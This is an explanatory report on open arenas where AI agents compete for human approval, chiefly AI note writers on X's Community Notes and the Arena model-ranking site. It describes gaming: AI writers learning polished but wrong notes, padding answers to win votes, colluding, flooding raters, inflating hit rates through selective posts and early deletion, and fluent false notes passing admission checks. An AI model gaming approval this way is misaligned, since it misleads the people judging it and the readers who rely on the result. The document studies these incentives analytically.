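# Open arenas where AI agents compete for human approval

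## What is an open submission arena, and where do AI agents already compete in one?

An open submission arena is a contest in which outside parties may enter their own AI agents and human approval decides the outcome. An AI agent here is a program that produces something for people to judge, such as an answer to a question, a correction to a social media post or a software fix. Most run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Two large arenas are already running. On Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, outside developers' AI writers propose notes and volunteers rate them. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between answers from rival models.

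An arena has four parts: entrants, an operator, judges and approval. Each entrant is an AI agent together with the person or company that runs it. Entrants are independent, with no one directing them as a group, and one entrant's gain is often another's loss. The operator runs the arena and sets its rules, including who may enter, how much each entrant may submit and how ratings or votes determine the result. The judges are the people who give those ratings or votes. Approval is the favourable rating, vote or acceptance that entrants compete for, and it must be scarce for there to be a contest.

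Approval can be scarce because of the rules, since only one model can top a ranking, or because the judges run out of time. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute think tank covering the seven months to March 2026, found that the vast majority of notes, whether written by people or AI, never got enough ratings for a verdict.

### Approval and quality

Suppose a homeowner is choosing between two roofers. She sees their quotes, brochures and manners, and later the finished tiles from the ground, but not the underlay beneath them, which determines whether the roof leaks in its tenth winter. Quality is what she would choose if she knew everything relevant, and approval is her signature on the quote. The two usually go together, because careless roofers tend to have unhappy former customers. But a roofer who spends less on the underlay and more on the brochure will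 win more jobs and build worse roofs. Gaming means raising approval without raising quality, and a roofer can do it even with a brochure that is entirely true.

An arena can reject good entries as well as approve bad ones. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials all disputed it, and both human and AI writers submitted corrections, but none of the corrections cleared the rating process.

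Bad entries can also succeed. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued for opening the programme to AI writers. Several of the researchers worked on the programme at X. They expected raters to select for the most helpful writers, but warned that a model trained to maximise helpfulness ratings may learn to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. Both predictions rest on selection by ratings, and which one comes true depends on how closely ratings track accuracy once entrants start trying to raise them.

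Approval also depends on who is judging and when. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena's votes to study rising standards among the people who judge language models. Arena suits this study because many of its models are fixed versions that the public judges for months, so a change in how people receive them cannot come from a change in the models.

### What sets an arena apart

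Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks with a fixed set of questions and an answer key. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced Arena's original site, sorts tests by whether their questions are static or live, and by whether answers are marked against a known truth or by human preference. Tests with static questions and known answers dominate because they are cheap to run and easy to repeat. But for many complex tasks nobody can write an answer key, so people judge the answers instead. *LitReview Arena* (2026) points out that a live arena is expensive to staff with experts, its questions drift over time, and other researchers struggle to reproduce its results. Human judges may also vote for an answer because it is charming, which an answer key would not reward.

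A team of agents with one owner is not an open arena, even if the agents check and criticise each other's work. The owner can read and rewrite the agents' instructions or switch an agent off, and cares only about their joint result, so coordination between them normally helps. An arena's operator sees little more than what the entrants submit, and coordination between entrants may harm the judges.

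An open arena most closely resembles the training of a single model on human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. This training also has a gap between approval and quality, but the developer chooses the raters, can examine the model at every stage, and can stop when the outputs turn glib. In an arena, many developers may each train a model this way against the same judges, and the operator can neither inspect nor stop the training. Li and colleagues propose training note-writing models on the raters' verdicts, and X's own AI writer includes a model trained in a similar way.

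X also runs *Collaborative Notes*, a feature in which its model Grok drafts a note and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions. Grok is the only drafter, so there is no contest. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines this feature.

### Community Notes

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note becomes visible to everyone on X only when it is "rated helpful", which requires approval from raters who usually disagree with one another, a scoring method called bridging. The first AI writer joined on 2 September 2025. AI notes enter the same pool as human ones, and only people rate them. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), 65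 AI accounts had started the admission process by June 2026, 32 of them had published notes for rating, and 19 were still active. Academic teams, including the one behind *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), run some of these accounts. DiResta, who researches election rumours, runs another and approves each of its notes by hand before submission. By far the largest entrant is X's own Community Writer, which produced 52% of the notes rated helpful that June.

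### Arena

Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities. It later became a company, LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026. A visitor types a request, reads two anonymous answers side by side, and votes for the better one, or votes that they are tied or both bad. The site then reveals which models wrote them. The platform chooses the pair, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only these blind votes count towards the public ranking, which a statistical model computes from the wins and losses. By the end of June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had gathered over 82 million votes. It makes money by selling evaluations to customers that include AI developers. Developers may also test several private variants, which are versions of a model that the public ranking does not name, before choosing one to release.

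### How far the two fit the definition

Both arenas set conditions. An AI writer on Community Notes must first pass automated checks on 50 trial notes. Arena's rulebook, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, limits the public ranking to models that are generally available or about to be, and requires at least 1,000 votes before a score appears.

The operator is also not fully independent of the entrants. X writes the rules of Community Notes and runs the Community Writer, the entrant that wins most often. Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme, say that the Community Writer uses only the public interface and faces the same admission checks and quotas as everyone else. This addresses the concern about special access, but X still has a stake in how its rules treat entrants like its own.

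### Older contests of the same kind

Several older contests share the structure, and AI agents now take part in them:

- Website owners compete for places near the top of search results, where people are most likely to click.
- Advertisers bid, mostly through software, for slots on pages and screens, and many pay only when a person clicks.
- In bug bounties, companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and someone on the staff has to work out which reports are real.
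- Strangers propose changes to open-source software, and a few maintainers, many of them unpaid, accept or refuse each one.
- Researchers submit papers to conferences, where volunteer reviewers recommend which to accept.

Search and advertising fit the definition less closely, because software ranks the entries and human approval affects the ranking mainly through clicks. They also have the longest record of entrants trying to manipulate the rankings.

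### Why arenas come under pressure

The same pool of judges applies roughly the same standards thousands of times, and entrants can see the results, so they learn what wins and do more of it. X's Community Writer does this openly. One of its components predicts whether raters will find a draft helpful and discards the weak ones, and another tracks ratings as they arrive and withdraws notes that look likely to fail. This kind of adaptation saves raters some work, but it becomes harmful when the easiest way to win approval is something other than writing better entries.

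An arena can select for persuasiveness without anyone intending it or trying to deceive. Suppose judges favor the entry with the highest sum of accuracy and appeal. An entrant that scores 8 for accuracy and 3 for appeal loses, 11 to 12, to a less accurate rival that scores 6 for each. If developers then copy the winner and drop the loser, the next round starts with more appeal and less accuracy. The less time judges have to check sources, the more weight appeal is likely to carry.

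Collusion means entrants acting together, with or without an agreement, to gain at the judges' or the operator's expense. This is possible because entrants compete only with each other. If they all put in less effort, none loses ground to a rival, and the judges get worse work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad survey, lists collusion among the main dangers of many AI systems interacting.

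A party that runs several accounts can coordinate them even more easily, and outsiders may not notice. In May 2026 Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* described a programme coming under the control of "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". By October DiResta was reporting that X itself ran the six dominant AI writers. This shows how easily a careful observer can misjudge who the entrants are. It is not evidence of collusion, and X's published code lists the accounts it uses.

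An open arena also lets in hostile entrants. A propagandist may want only to display one misleading note during one week in November and not care what happens to the account later. Admission checks catch only what an entrant does during the checks. Judging is open too, so an attacker can recruit or fake voters instead of building a better agent. Li and colleagues therefore want operators to verify that each rater is a distinct human and to limit accounts that coordinate their ratings.

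Entrants can also flood an arena by submitting more than the judges have time to examine. AI has made submitting nearly effortless, but volunteers' attention is as scarce as ever. On Community Notes, a note effectively needs ten ratings to be rated helpful. If volunteers supply 10,000 ratings a day (an invented figure), at most 1,000 notes a day can reach that status, however many are submitted. If entrants submitted 5,000, the average note would get two ratings, and good notes would fail along with bad ones. Each entrant still has a reason to submit more, because its extra notes mostly draw attention away from other entrants' notes. X therefore ties each AI writer's daily quota to its past results.

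### Equilibrium

To work out where such pressures lead, economists and computer scientists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each entrant, where no entrant can do better by changing only its own. Suppose two models are equally good, and each developer can have its model write either plain or padded answers. Suppose also that judges who see a plain answer beside a padded one prefer the padded one 70 times in 100, because it looks more thorough. The table shows each entrant's wins per 100 votes, with the first entrant's number first.

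| | Second writes plainly | Second pads |
|---|---|---|
| **First writes plainly** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **First pads** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If both entrants write plainly, either can go from 50 wins to 70 by padding its answers, so that arrangement will not last. If both pad, an entrant that returns to plain writing drops from 50 wins to 30. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to pad. Neither entrant benefits, because each still wins 50, and the judges have longer answers to read.

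The operator can change the equilibrium by changing the scoring rule. If a new rule discounts length so that a padded answer beats a plain one only 45 times in 100, an entrant that pads alone does worse than if it wrote plainly, and the equilibrium is for both to write plainly. Arena already adjusts its scores for style in a similar way. Entrants don't have to calculate anything to reach the equilibrium, since copying winners and retiring losers can lead them there.

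The idea gives no timetable for entrants to learn what wins approval, and the field may change before they do. Three new models entered Arena's overall list in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, in third, seventh and eighteenth place, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese digest of Arena's rankings.

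## How does Community Notes decide which AI-written notes are shown?

X lets AI writers propose notes, but only people can approve them. Li and colleagues described this arrangement in June 2025, before X admitted its first AI writer. They argued that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, regardless of who drafts them. Software can therefore do the slow work of finding misleading posts, researching them and drafting corrections, as long as a varied group of people decides what appears.

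The plan to train the AI writers on the raters' verdicts is called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Ordinary training on human feedback uses a second model, the reward model, to predict what a small group of people will prefer. In the community version, the reward model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would each rate a draft. Software would combine these predicted ratings to estimate the note's Community Notes score, and the developer would train the writer to raise that estimate. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which trains a model on citations of scientific papers.

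Li and colleagues warned that AI-written notes could be polished but wrong. A capable model may also be able to assemble solid-looking evidence for nearly any claim, so raters would be more reassured by a note's sources than they should be. They expected an AI writer trained only on the predicted score to settle into one bland, inoffensive style, and suggested rewarding unusual notes as well. They also warned that human volunteers might lose interest in writing and that the volume of AI-written notes might overwhelm raters. To help raters spot errors, they suggested having one AI attack a note and another defend it, with the rater deciding between them.

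A user might post a four-year-old video of a flooded underground station and claim the flood happened this morning. An AI writer could write a note correcting the post.

### Getting admitted

The developer first needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number. The AI writer then submits trial notes that raters never see. Miller and colleagues describe three automated checks on the latest 50 trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must rate at least 98% as free of harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on past ratings. It predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims and avoids opinion. At least 30% of the trial notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that raters have approved in the past, and no more than 30% may score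 below the 5th percentile.

None of these checks tests whether a note is true, so a fluent false note with a working link could pass all three. According to the developer documentation for X's *Community Notes*, developers can also have a draft evaluated before they submit it, so they can keep rewriting it until the score is high enough. Of the 52 accounts that had submitted all 50 trial notes by June 2026, only five failed. The test keeps out broken and abusive software, while raters judge the individual notes.

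### Finding a post

Human contributors may write a note on any post, while AI writers choose posts from four feeds. X fills these feeds according to how many users seem to doubt a post. Users signal doubt by requesting a note or by asking Grok in a reply whether the post is true. X also considers how each person's earlier requests turned out. A post usually enters the largest feed first and moves into smaller ones as requests build up.

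| Feed | What puts a post there | Posts a day | Median age of posts | What a writer needs for access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests | 428 | 10 hours | Nothing further |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10 hours | At least 100 notes written, a hit rate of at least 5%, and no more than 10% rated not helpful |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 9 hours | The same as for Large |
| XXL | One indirect sign of doubt | 24,389 | 3 hours | The same, plus at least 100 more notes rated helpful than not helpful in the past 90 days |

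The flood video might appear in the XXL feed while it is still spreading, since a tenth of the posts there arrive within nine minutes of publication. But only writers with a long record of approved notes can see it that early. Newcomers have to wait until several people have asked for a note, and by then the video may have lost most of its audience. Writers who succeed early therefore gain a lasting advantage in speed, in addition to any advantage in skill.

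### Writing the note

X's own entrant, the Community Writer, uses all four feeds. Its first component, the Notable Post Model, estimates the chance that a post will receive a note rated helpful, whoever writes the note. The model uses the post's text, its author's history, and its number of views, likes and replies. X switches the model off for the Small feed, which has the highest share of posts that later receive a note rated helpful. In June 2026, the model let through only 17% of the posts in the XXL feed, which saves a great deal of work but reduces coverage somewhat. The XXL feed contained 73% of the posts on which human writers had a note rated helpful, and the filtered feed contained 56%.

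Two language models then research the flood video. One is Grok 4.20, a general model with long instructions to write notes that are convincing, concise, objective and well sourced. The other, CN Grok, is a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data, and it has a short prompt. Both can search the web and X, examine images and video, and decline to write a note if the post needs no correction. Each writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best one from each model. X limits a note to 280 characters, including a link to a source, which leaves little room for nuance.

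The chosen drafts go through filters that X calls rejectors. The Helpfulness Rejector is another customised Grok model, trained to predict whether raters will approve a given note on a given post. X makes it more lenient when many users have asked for a note. To avoid repeating recent mistakes, the Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the 100 latest notes that raters approved and the 100 latest that raters rejected or the Community Writer withdrew after poor ratings. For posts with pictures or video, the Screenshot Rejector compares the post with images of the cited web pages. If the draft dates the flood clip to four years ago, the source must contain that exact clip, and a different video of the same station would not be enough.

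The Community Writer submits the CN Grok draft if it passes every filter. During June 2026, it also submitted a competing Grok 4.20 draft on a random tenth of posts where both drafts had passed. Most drafts fail the filters. The Community Writer submitted a note for only 12% of the XXL posts for which it had drafted one, and raters approved notes on about a tenth of those.

### How the ratings become a score

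Purple text labels the submitted note as AI-written. When X opened the programme to AI writers, it promised this label and an equal standard for human and AI notes, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. Volunteers rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

X does not simply average these numbers. Its core scoring program tries to explain every rating in the system with one formula:

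predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program chooses all these values together so that its predictions come as close as possible to the actual ratings. No one tells it the raters' politics. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) explains that the program places raters' viewpoints on a line, close together if the raters judge the same notes alike and far apart if they judge them differently. Zero is the neutral midpoint. The last term is positive when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides, so it accounts for the approval a note gets from raters on its own side. The note's helpfulness is the approval that remains, and X uses that number to decide whether to show the note.

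Suppose the overall mean is 0.2 and 40 equally lenient people rate a one-sided note and an even-handed one. Of the raters, 32 have a viewpoint of −1 and 8 have a viewpoint of +1. The larger group rates the one-sided note helpful, and the smaller group rates it not helpful. In each group, half rate the even-handed note helpful and half rate it somewhat helpful.

| | One-sided note | Even-handed note |
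|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the 32 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from the 8 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from all 40 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.55 |

A plain average would rank the one-sided note first. The formula gives that note a helpfulness of 0.30 and a viewpoint of −0.50, the only values that produce a rating of 1 from the larger camp (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) and 0 from the smaller one (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5). The even-handed note needs no viewpoint term, so all of its approval above 0.2 counts as helpfulness, which gives 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. Replacing the 32 supporters with 320 would raise the one-sided note's average but leave its helpfulness at 0.30.

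### The threshold

According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the core scorer currently requires a note to have a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and to meet other conditions, including a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings. The one-sided note fails on both helpfulness and viewpoint. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reruns the core scorer and classifies notes as not helpful if their helpfulness is −0.08 or lower. Notes between the two thresholds need more ratings.

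Outsiders can check such descriptions because X publishes the code and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the scoring, and 99.7% of its verdicts matched X's. In November 2025, after that test, X added another scorer, which can approve notes with fewer ratings once the core scorer has evaluated them. In Laprevotte's approximate reconstruction of the core scorer, only 59% of the notes that X displayed met both the helpfulness and the viewpoint condition. The 0.40 figure is therefore a good guide to what the system rewards, but a note can also be approved another way.

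A good note also needs enough ratings. The program penalises high helpfulness values, and does so five times as heavily as strong viewpoints, to avoid publishing notes on the strength of a few lucky or coordinated ratings. Laprevotte shows that the effect is like giving each note about nine imaginary ratings that contain no sign of special approval. If a note has k real ratings, they must on average exceed what the program would otherwise expect of those raters by at least

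0.40 × (1 + 9/k)

That comes to 0.76 with 10 ratings, 0.58 with 20 and 0.49 with 40. The even-handed note, at 0.55, would fail after 20 ratings and pass after 40 of the same kind. Because the overall mean is 0.2, a fully favourable rating from an average rater exceeds expectation by only 0.8. A note with ten ratings therefore needs nearly unanimous support.

Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had met every other core condition but lacked the required helpfulness score. A third of them would have reached that score if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. For an AI writer, choosing a post that people will see therefore matters almost as much as writing a note that they will like.

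The formula also models only one line of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 213 million ratings to allow two. The first line separated left from right. The second was largely independent of politics, and they interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. They acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Still, an AI writer trained on these verdicts will probably learn to avoid notes that divide people by their trust in institutions, even if left and right agree on them.

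### Deletion or display

The Community Writer fetches the latest rating counts for its flood note every 60 seconds. X groups these counts by whether the raters' viewpoints are negative, neutral or positive. A statistical model then estimates whether the note will succeed. After only three or four ratings, the Community Writer deletes the note if the model is very confident that it will fail. From five ratings onwards, it deletes the note at a lower level of confidence. Other AI writers may do the same, but X gives live ratings only to those that meet the 90-day condition for the XXL feed.

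The Community Writer drafts a revision after one hour, and again after three, if the note is still undecided. It submits the new version only if another filter finds a meaningful improvement, such as better sourcing or a more concise argument. Raters may then see two of its notes on the same post.

X recalculates the scores every hour. Once the flood note passes, X usually holds it back for 30 to 60 minutes and then shows it to everyone. Later ratings can still remove it until two weeks after the writer created it, when X locks its status permanently.

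### How past verdicts set the quota

The verdict on the flood note also affects how many notes its writer may submit in future. X sets this quota using the writer's hit rate, which is the number of helpful verdicts minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the number of notes counted. X calculates the rate once over the last 100 notes and once over 14 days, and uses the higher result. The 14-day calculation leaves out notes with no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, so that choosing posts few people saw does not count against writers.

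| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The quota rises in a straight line between these points. The formula doesn't apply to human writers. Of their notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful. The difference is a hit rate of 1.4%, which would give an AI writer the usual minimum of five notes a day.

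X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day. A writer that has submitted fewer than 20 notes may normally submit ten a day. Any writer's limit falls to five if raters find at least three of its last five decided notes unhelpful, and to two if they find at least eight of its last ten unhelpful. Otherwise, an established writer's limit cannot exceed five times its average daily output over the past 30 days, so a sudden run of success does not immediately let it submit hundreds of notes.

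Writers have a strong reason to be selective because the daily limit rises steeply with the hit rate. Suppose a writer submits notes on 100 posts, all of which count towards its hit rate, and raters find 14 helpful and 4 unhelpful. Its hit rate is (14 − 4)/100, or 10%, and it may submit 50 notes a day. If it had written only the 40 easiest notes, with 9 found helpful and 1 unhelpful, its hit rate would have been (9 − 1)/40, or 20%, and it could submit 500 notes a day.

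By skipping 60 posts, the selective writer has deprived readers of five notes that raters would have approved, but nearly 23% of its notes are rated helpful instead of 14%. If it can find enough easy posts to use its full quota at the same hit rate, it will gain a net 100 helpful verdicts a day, compared with 5 if it were less selective. Skipping the harder posts is a reasonable trade-off when volunteers' time is the main constraint.

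But a post is "easy" here if a note on it is likely to win agreement, which is different from the post being important or clearly false. An old flood clip with a traceable original is an ideal target. A misleading claim about immigration may do more harm, but an accurate correction could divide the raters and lower the writer's hit rate.

A writer can also raise its quota by deleting notes. A deleted note still counts in the total, but it does not count as unhelpful if the writer deletes it before raters reach a verdict. If the first writer had deleted its four unhelpful notes in time, its hit rate would have been 14/100 and its quota 170 a day instead of 50, with the same 14 helpful notes. Rewarding early deletion saves raters some work, but it also makes the hit rate partly a measure of how well a writer interprets early ratings.

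### Where the Community Writer optimises approval

Miller and colleagues write that note production and deletion should be "tuned to maximize CRH notes shown on X", where CRH is the status of notes rated helpful. Almost every stage relies on raters' past verdicts. The Notable Post Model was trained on posts that did or did not receive an approved note. ClaimOpinion was trained on raters' verdicts and the reasons they selected. The Helpfulness Rejector and the deletion model predict the outcome of the rating process, and CN Grok's training uses what people found helpful in the past.

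This comes close to the method that Li and colleagues proposed, though theirs would simulate raters with different viewpoints and might also reward originality. Miller and colleagues describe CN Grok's training only in outline. They also note that X bars developers from using its interfaces or content to train a foundation or frontier model (a large general-purpose model). X has trained Grok further on Community Notes data, so CN Grok appears to have a training option that outside developers lack, even though it faces the same admission test and quota. It is less clear how far the ban extends to the ratings that X publishes under a separate licence.

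If raters usually notice false claims, a model that predicts their verdicts will learn to discard false drafts, so optimising for approval is not the same as gaming the system. The model cannot learn to discard errors that raters miss, because wrong notes they approved count as successes in its training data. The Screenshot Rejector offers some independent protection because it compares the note's evidence with the post, but it works only on posts with pictures or video. For text-only posts, the main safeguards before submission are the two writing models' own research and the Helpfulness Rejector. The Helpfulness Rejector can also look up sources, but X trained it to predict raters' decisions.

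## What happened when AI writers competed for raters' approval on Community Notes?

In the programme's first seven months, raters approved AI-written notes about twice as often as human-written ones. The R Street Institute analysed X's public data on 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. It identified AI writers by the enrolment status X gives to accounts that use its AI interface. The 24 active AI writers wrote 31,464 notes. X showed 18.0% of these to everyone, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes.

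Most AI notes and most human notes never got a verdict, so R Street also looked at those that did. Raters found 88.8% of the 6,391 AI notes in this group helpful, compared with 68.5% of the 51,248 human notes. R Street treats this rate as a sign of quality, although it measures only raters' approval.

AI notes also took less of the volunteers' time. R Street divided the total ratings on each group's notes, including notes that X never showed, by the number X did show. The result was 304 ratings per shown AI note and 908 per shown human note. The AI figure was lower because AI notes were twice as likely to be shown and received fewer ratings each, about 55 on average compared with 81 for human notes.

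A study of a single AI writer got the opposite raw result, with human notes ahead of the AI's. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran their own entrant from November 2025 to January 2026. It used one of X's Grok models for research and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for writing, and it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* compares these with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

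| | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute: all notes on X | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*: notes on posts its AI writer chose | 13.07% | 18.02% |

### Why the raw results point opposite ways

Human writers did twice as well in the second study as in the first, and the most likely reason is that the studies covered different posts. X's feeds and quotas steer AI writers towards promising posts, while people can write notes on any post. R Street found that many human notes flag cryptocurrency spam, and that 17.6% of human notes are on posts that their writers classified as not misleading. AI writers cannot submit notes of that second kind.

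Some of the "human" notes may also come from software. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an analysis from Columbia University's Tow Center, mentions an account outside the official AI interface that had written more than 50,000 notes in a year. All of them warned about deceptive websites. R Street's method would count such an account as human.

R Street therefore compared AI notes on promising posts with human notes on all kinds of posts. When Li and Bakker restricted the comparison to posts that their AI writer had picked, the human success rate rose to 18%. The two studies cover different months, so they are only roughly comparable, but together they suggest that much of the AI advantage in R Street's figures comes from choosing posts well rather than writing better notes. Choosing posts well is still useful when raters are short of time.

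The choice of post can also make notes less likely to be shown, as with X's Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and contributors improve. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* covers 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. They were shown less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, but most were on posts that had neither of those kinds of note, and few people rated the collaborative ones.

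Li and Bakker's AI writer fell behind because it had to wait for users to flag a post. On the 814 posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings, and the median human note had 51 while the median AI note had 22. X penalizes notes with few ratings. Under Laprevotte's formula for that penalty, a note with 22 ratings must beat expectations by an average of 0.56 to be shown, compared with 0.47 for a note with 51.

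Li and Bakker found no evidence that AI notes collected fewer ratings than human notes written at about the same time, as they might have if raters had been avoiding notes labelled as AI-written. Nearly half of the posts their AI writer chose had no human note, so the 13.07% in their raw comparison includes many posts that allowed no comparison.

### The advantage after allowing for timing

Li and Bakker dealt with the problem in two ways. They first modelled individual ratings, on X's scale from 0 to 1, instead of final verdicts. Their model accounts for each rater's viewpoint and usual generosity. For a rater in the political centre, it predicts a rating of 0.785 for a human note and 0.104 more for an AI note. A version that accounts for differences between posts estimates the gap at 0.066.

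The second was to keep only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a given post, and then rerun X's scoring program on those. This left 13,721 ratings on 663 posts. The AI notes had an average helpfulness of 0.21, and the human notes had 0.18. Slightly more AI notes would have been shown, 2.40% against 1.89%, but chance could easily explain that difference. (Both rates are low because so few ratings remained for each note.)

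AI notes had a modest advantage when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. Raters gave both notes the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time, and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time.

The AI advantage also depends on who is rating. On X's viewpoint scale, raters on the left have negative values and those on the right have positive ones. Li and Bakker's fitted equation implies that raters on the right would prefer the human notes beyond about 0.55, while raters on the left would do so only beyond about −1. Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as having broader acceptance across the political spectrum. This is true of the average ratings from the left, centre and right, but probably not of committed partisans on the right, whose agreement a note may need on a contested subject.

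These results come from one AI writer, which its developers had refined for a month. R Street found that AI accounts varied widely. The seven largest all had more than 86% of their decided notes rated helpful, while two small accounts, at 31.6% and 46.2%, did worse than the average human.

### Notes that nobody needed

Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post did not need a note. R Street found that raters gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes and 42.4% of those on human notes. They gave it 277,282 times for AI notes. R Street estimates that each rating takes a minute and a half, so these ratings took volunteers about 6,900 hours.

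Many of the rejected notes were accurate. One correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme, but the post was only making a pop-culture joke. Another established that a public figure had been at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Li and Bakker found the same weakness in their own writer, even though it had skipped 29% of the posts it retrieved because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone.

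Raters catch this failure of judgement fairly well, because a reader who gets the joke can see without checking any sources that the correction is pointless.

### How one entrant came to write half of the visible notes

The early AI writers came from independent developers and researchers. In *World's First AI Community Note* (nathanpmyoung), a developer celebrates the first success and reports that his team's notes had more than 700,000 views in three weeks. By November 2025, the most prolific contributor, human or AI, was an AI account randomly named Zesty Walnut Grackle. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that the account had published 1,143 notes since the start of September, 174 of them rated helpful.

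Even so, AI writers were still a minor part of the programme. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* put their share of helpful notes at 11% that December. R Street, using data up to March, expected AI to write 10% to 20% of all notes by mid-2026, but in June X's own Community Writer alone wrote 41% of all notes.

By September, X's six accounts were writing more than 90% of all AI notes, according to *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), an article co-written with Mantzarlis for the news site Indicator. Until X published its code, Indicator had thought hobbyists and researchers ran the leading accounts.

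| Period | Accounts counted | Share of visible notes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% | CJR |
| December 2025 | All AI writers | 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | All AI writers | About 18% | Indicator |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | X's six accounts | 55% | DiResta |

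Of the 65 accounts that had begun the admission process by June, only 19 were still active, several of which were X's own. Five had failed the checks. The other 41 had stopped participating, and Miller and colleagues do not say why. Thirteen stopped during the trial notes, 15 after passing but before publishing anything, and 13 after publishing.

X's writer also used ratings more efficiently than its competitors did. It produced 52% of the notes shown in June with 22% of all ratings, which is nearly four times as many shown notes per rating as all other writers combined. Part of this advantage comes from its early deletions. But DiResta and Mantzarlis calculate that, counting deleted notes, raters approve only about 9% of the notes X's AI submits, a rate similar to other leading AI writers and worse than some of the most prolific people.

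Speed probably helped X's Community Writer too, since it usually posts first, whereas arriving late hurt Li and Bakker's writer. Where someone else also proposed a note, the Community Writer had the earliest surviving one on 60% of posts, and its note came before those of every other AI writer on 95%. Its notes received 55% of all views of helpful notes. Early notes collect extra ratings, which add to the head start that X's feeds already give successful writers.

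### Whether AI notes added to human ones

Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as additive. The daily number of helpful notes grew by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer joined, and 20 September 2026. Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no notes proposed by humans, and 30% had none proposed by AI. They take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. It could equally mean that no person would have written about those posts, or that people had given up trying to write notes before the AI did.

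The September figures suggest that human writers were producing fewer helpful notes than before AI writers arrived. Suppose raters had approved 100 notes a day before then. An 86% increase makes 186. X's six accounts wrote 55% of those, or about 102, which leaves 84 for everyone else, including the other AI writers. Human output had therefore fallen by at least 16%, if the two sets of figures are comparable (they cover slightly different days).

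AI writers are not necessarily the cause. R Street found that humans wrote a steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through March, while AI output grew from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. Indicator also cites research in which requests, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after X launched a version of Grok that users could question directly. People who can get an instant answer from a chatbot may see less point in writing a note.

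### An operator that also competes

X has responded to concerns about fairness by saying that its writer uses the public interface and follows the same rules as everyone else's. X does not direct the human raters, and it has released the writer's code for anyone to use or inspect.

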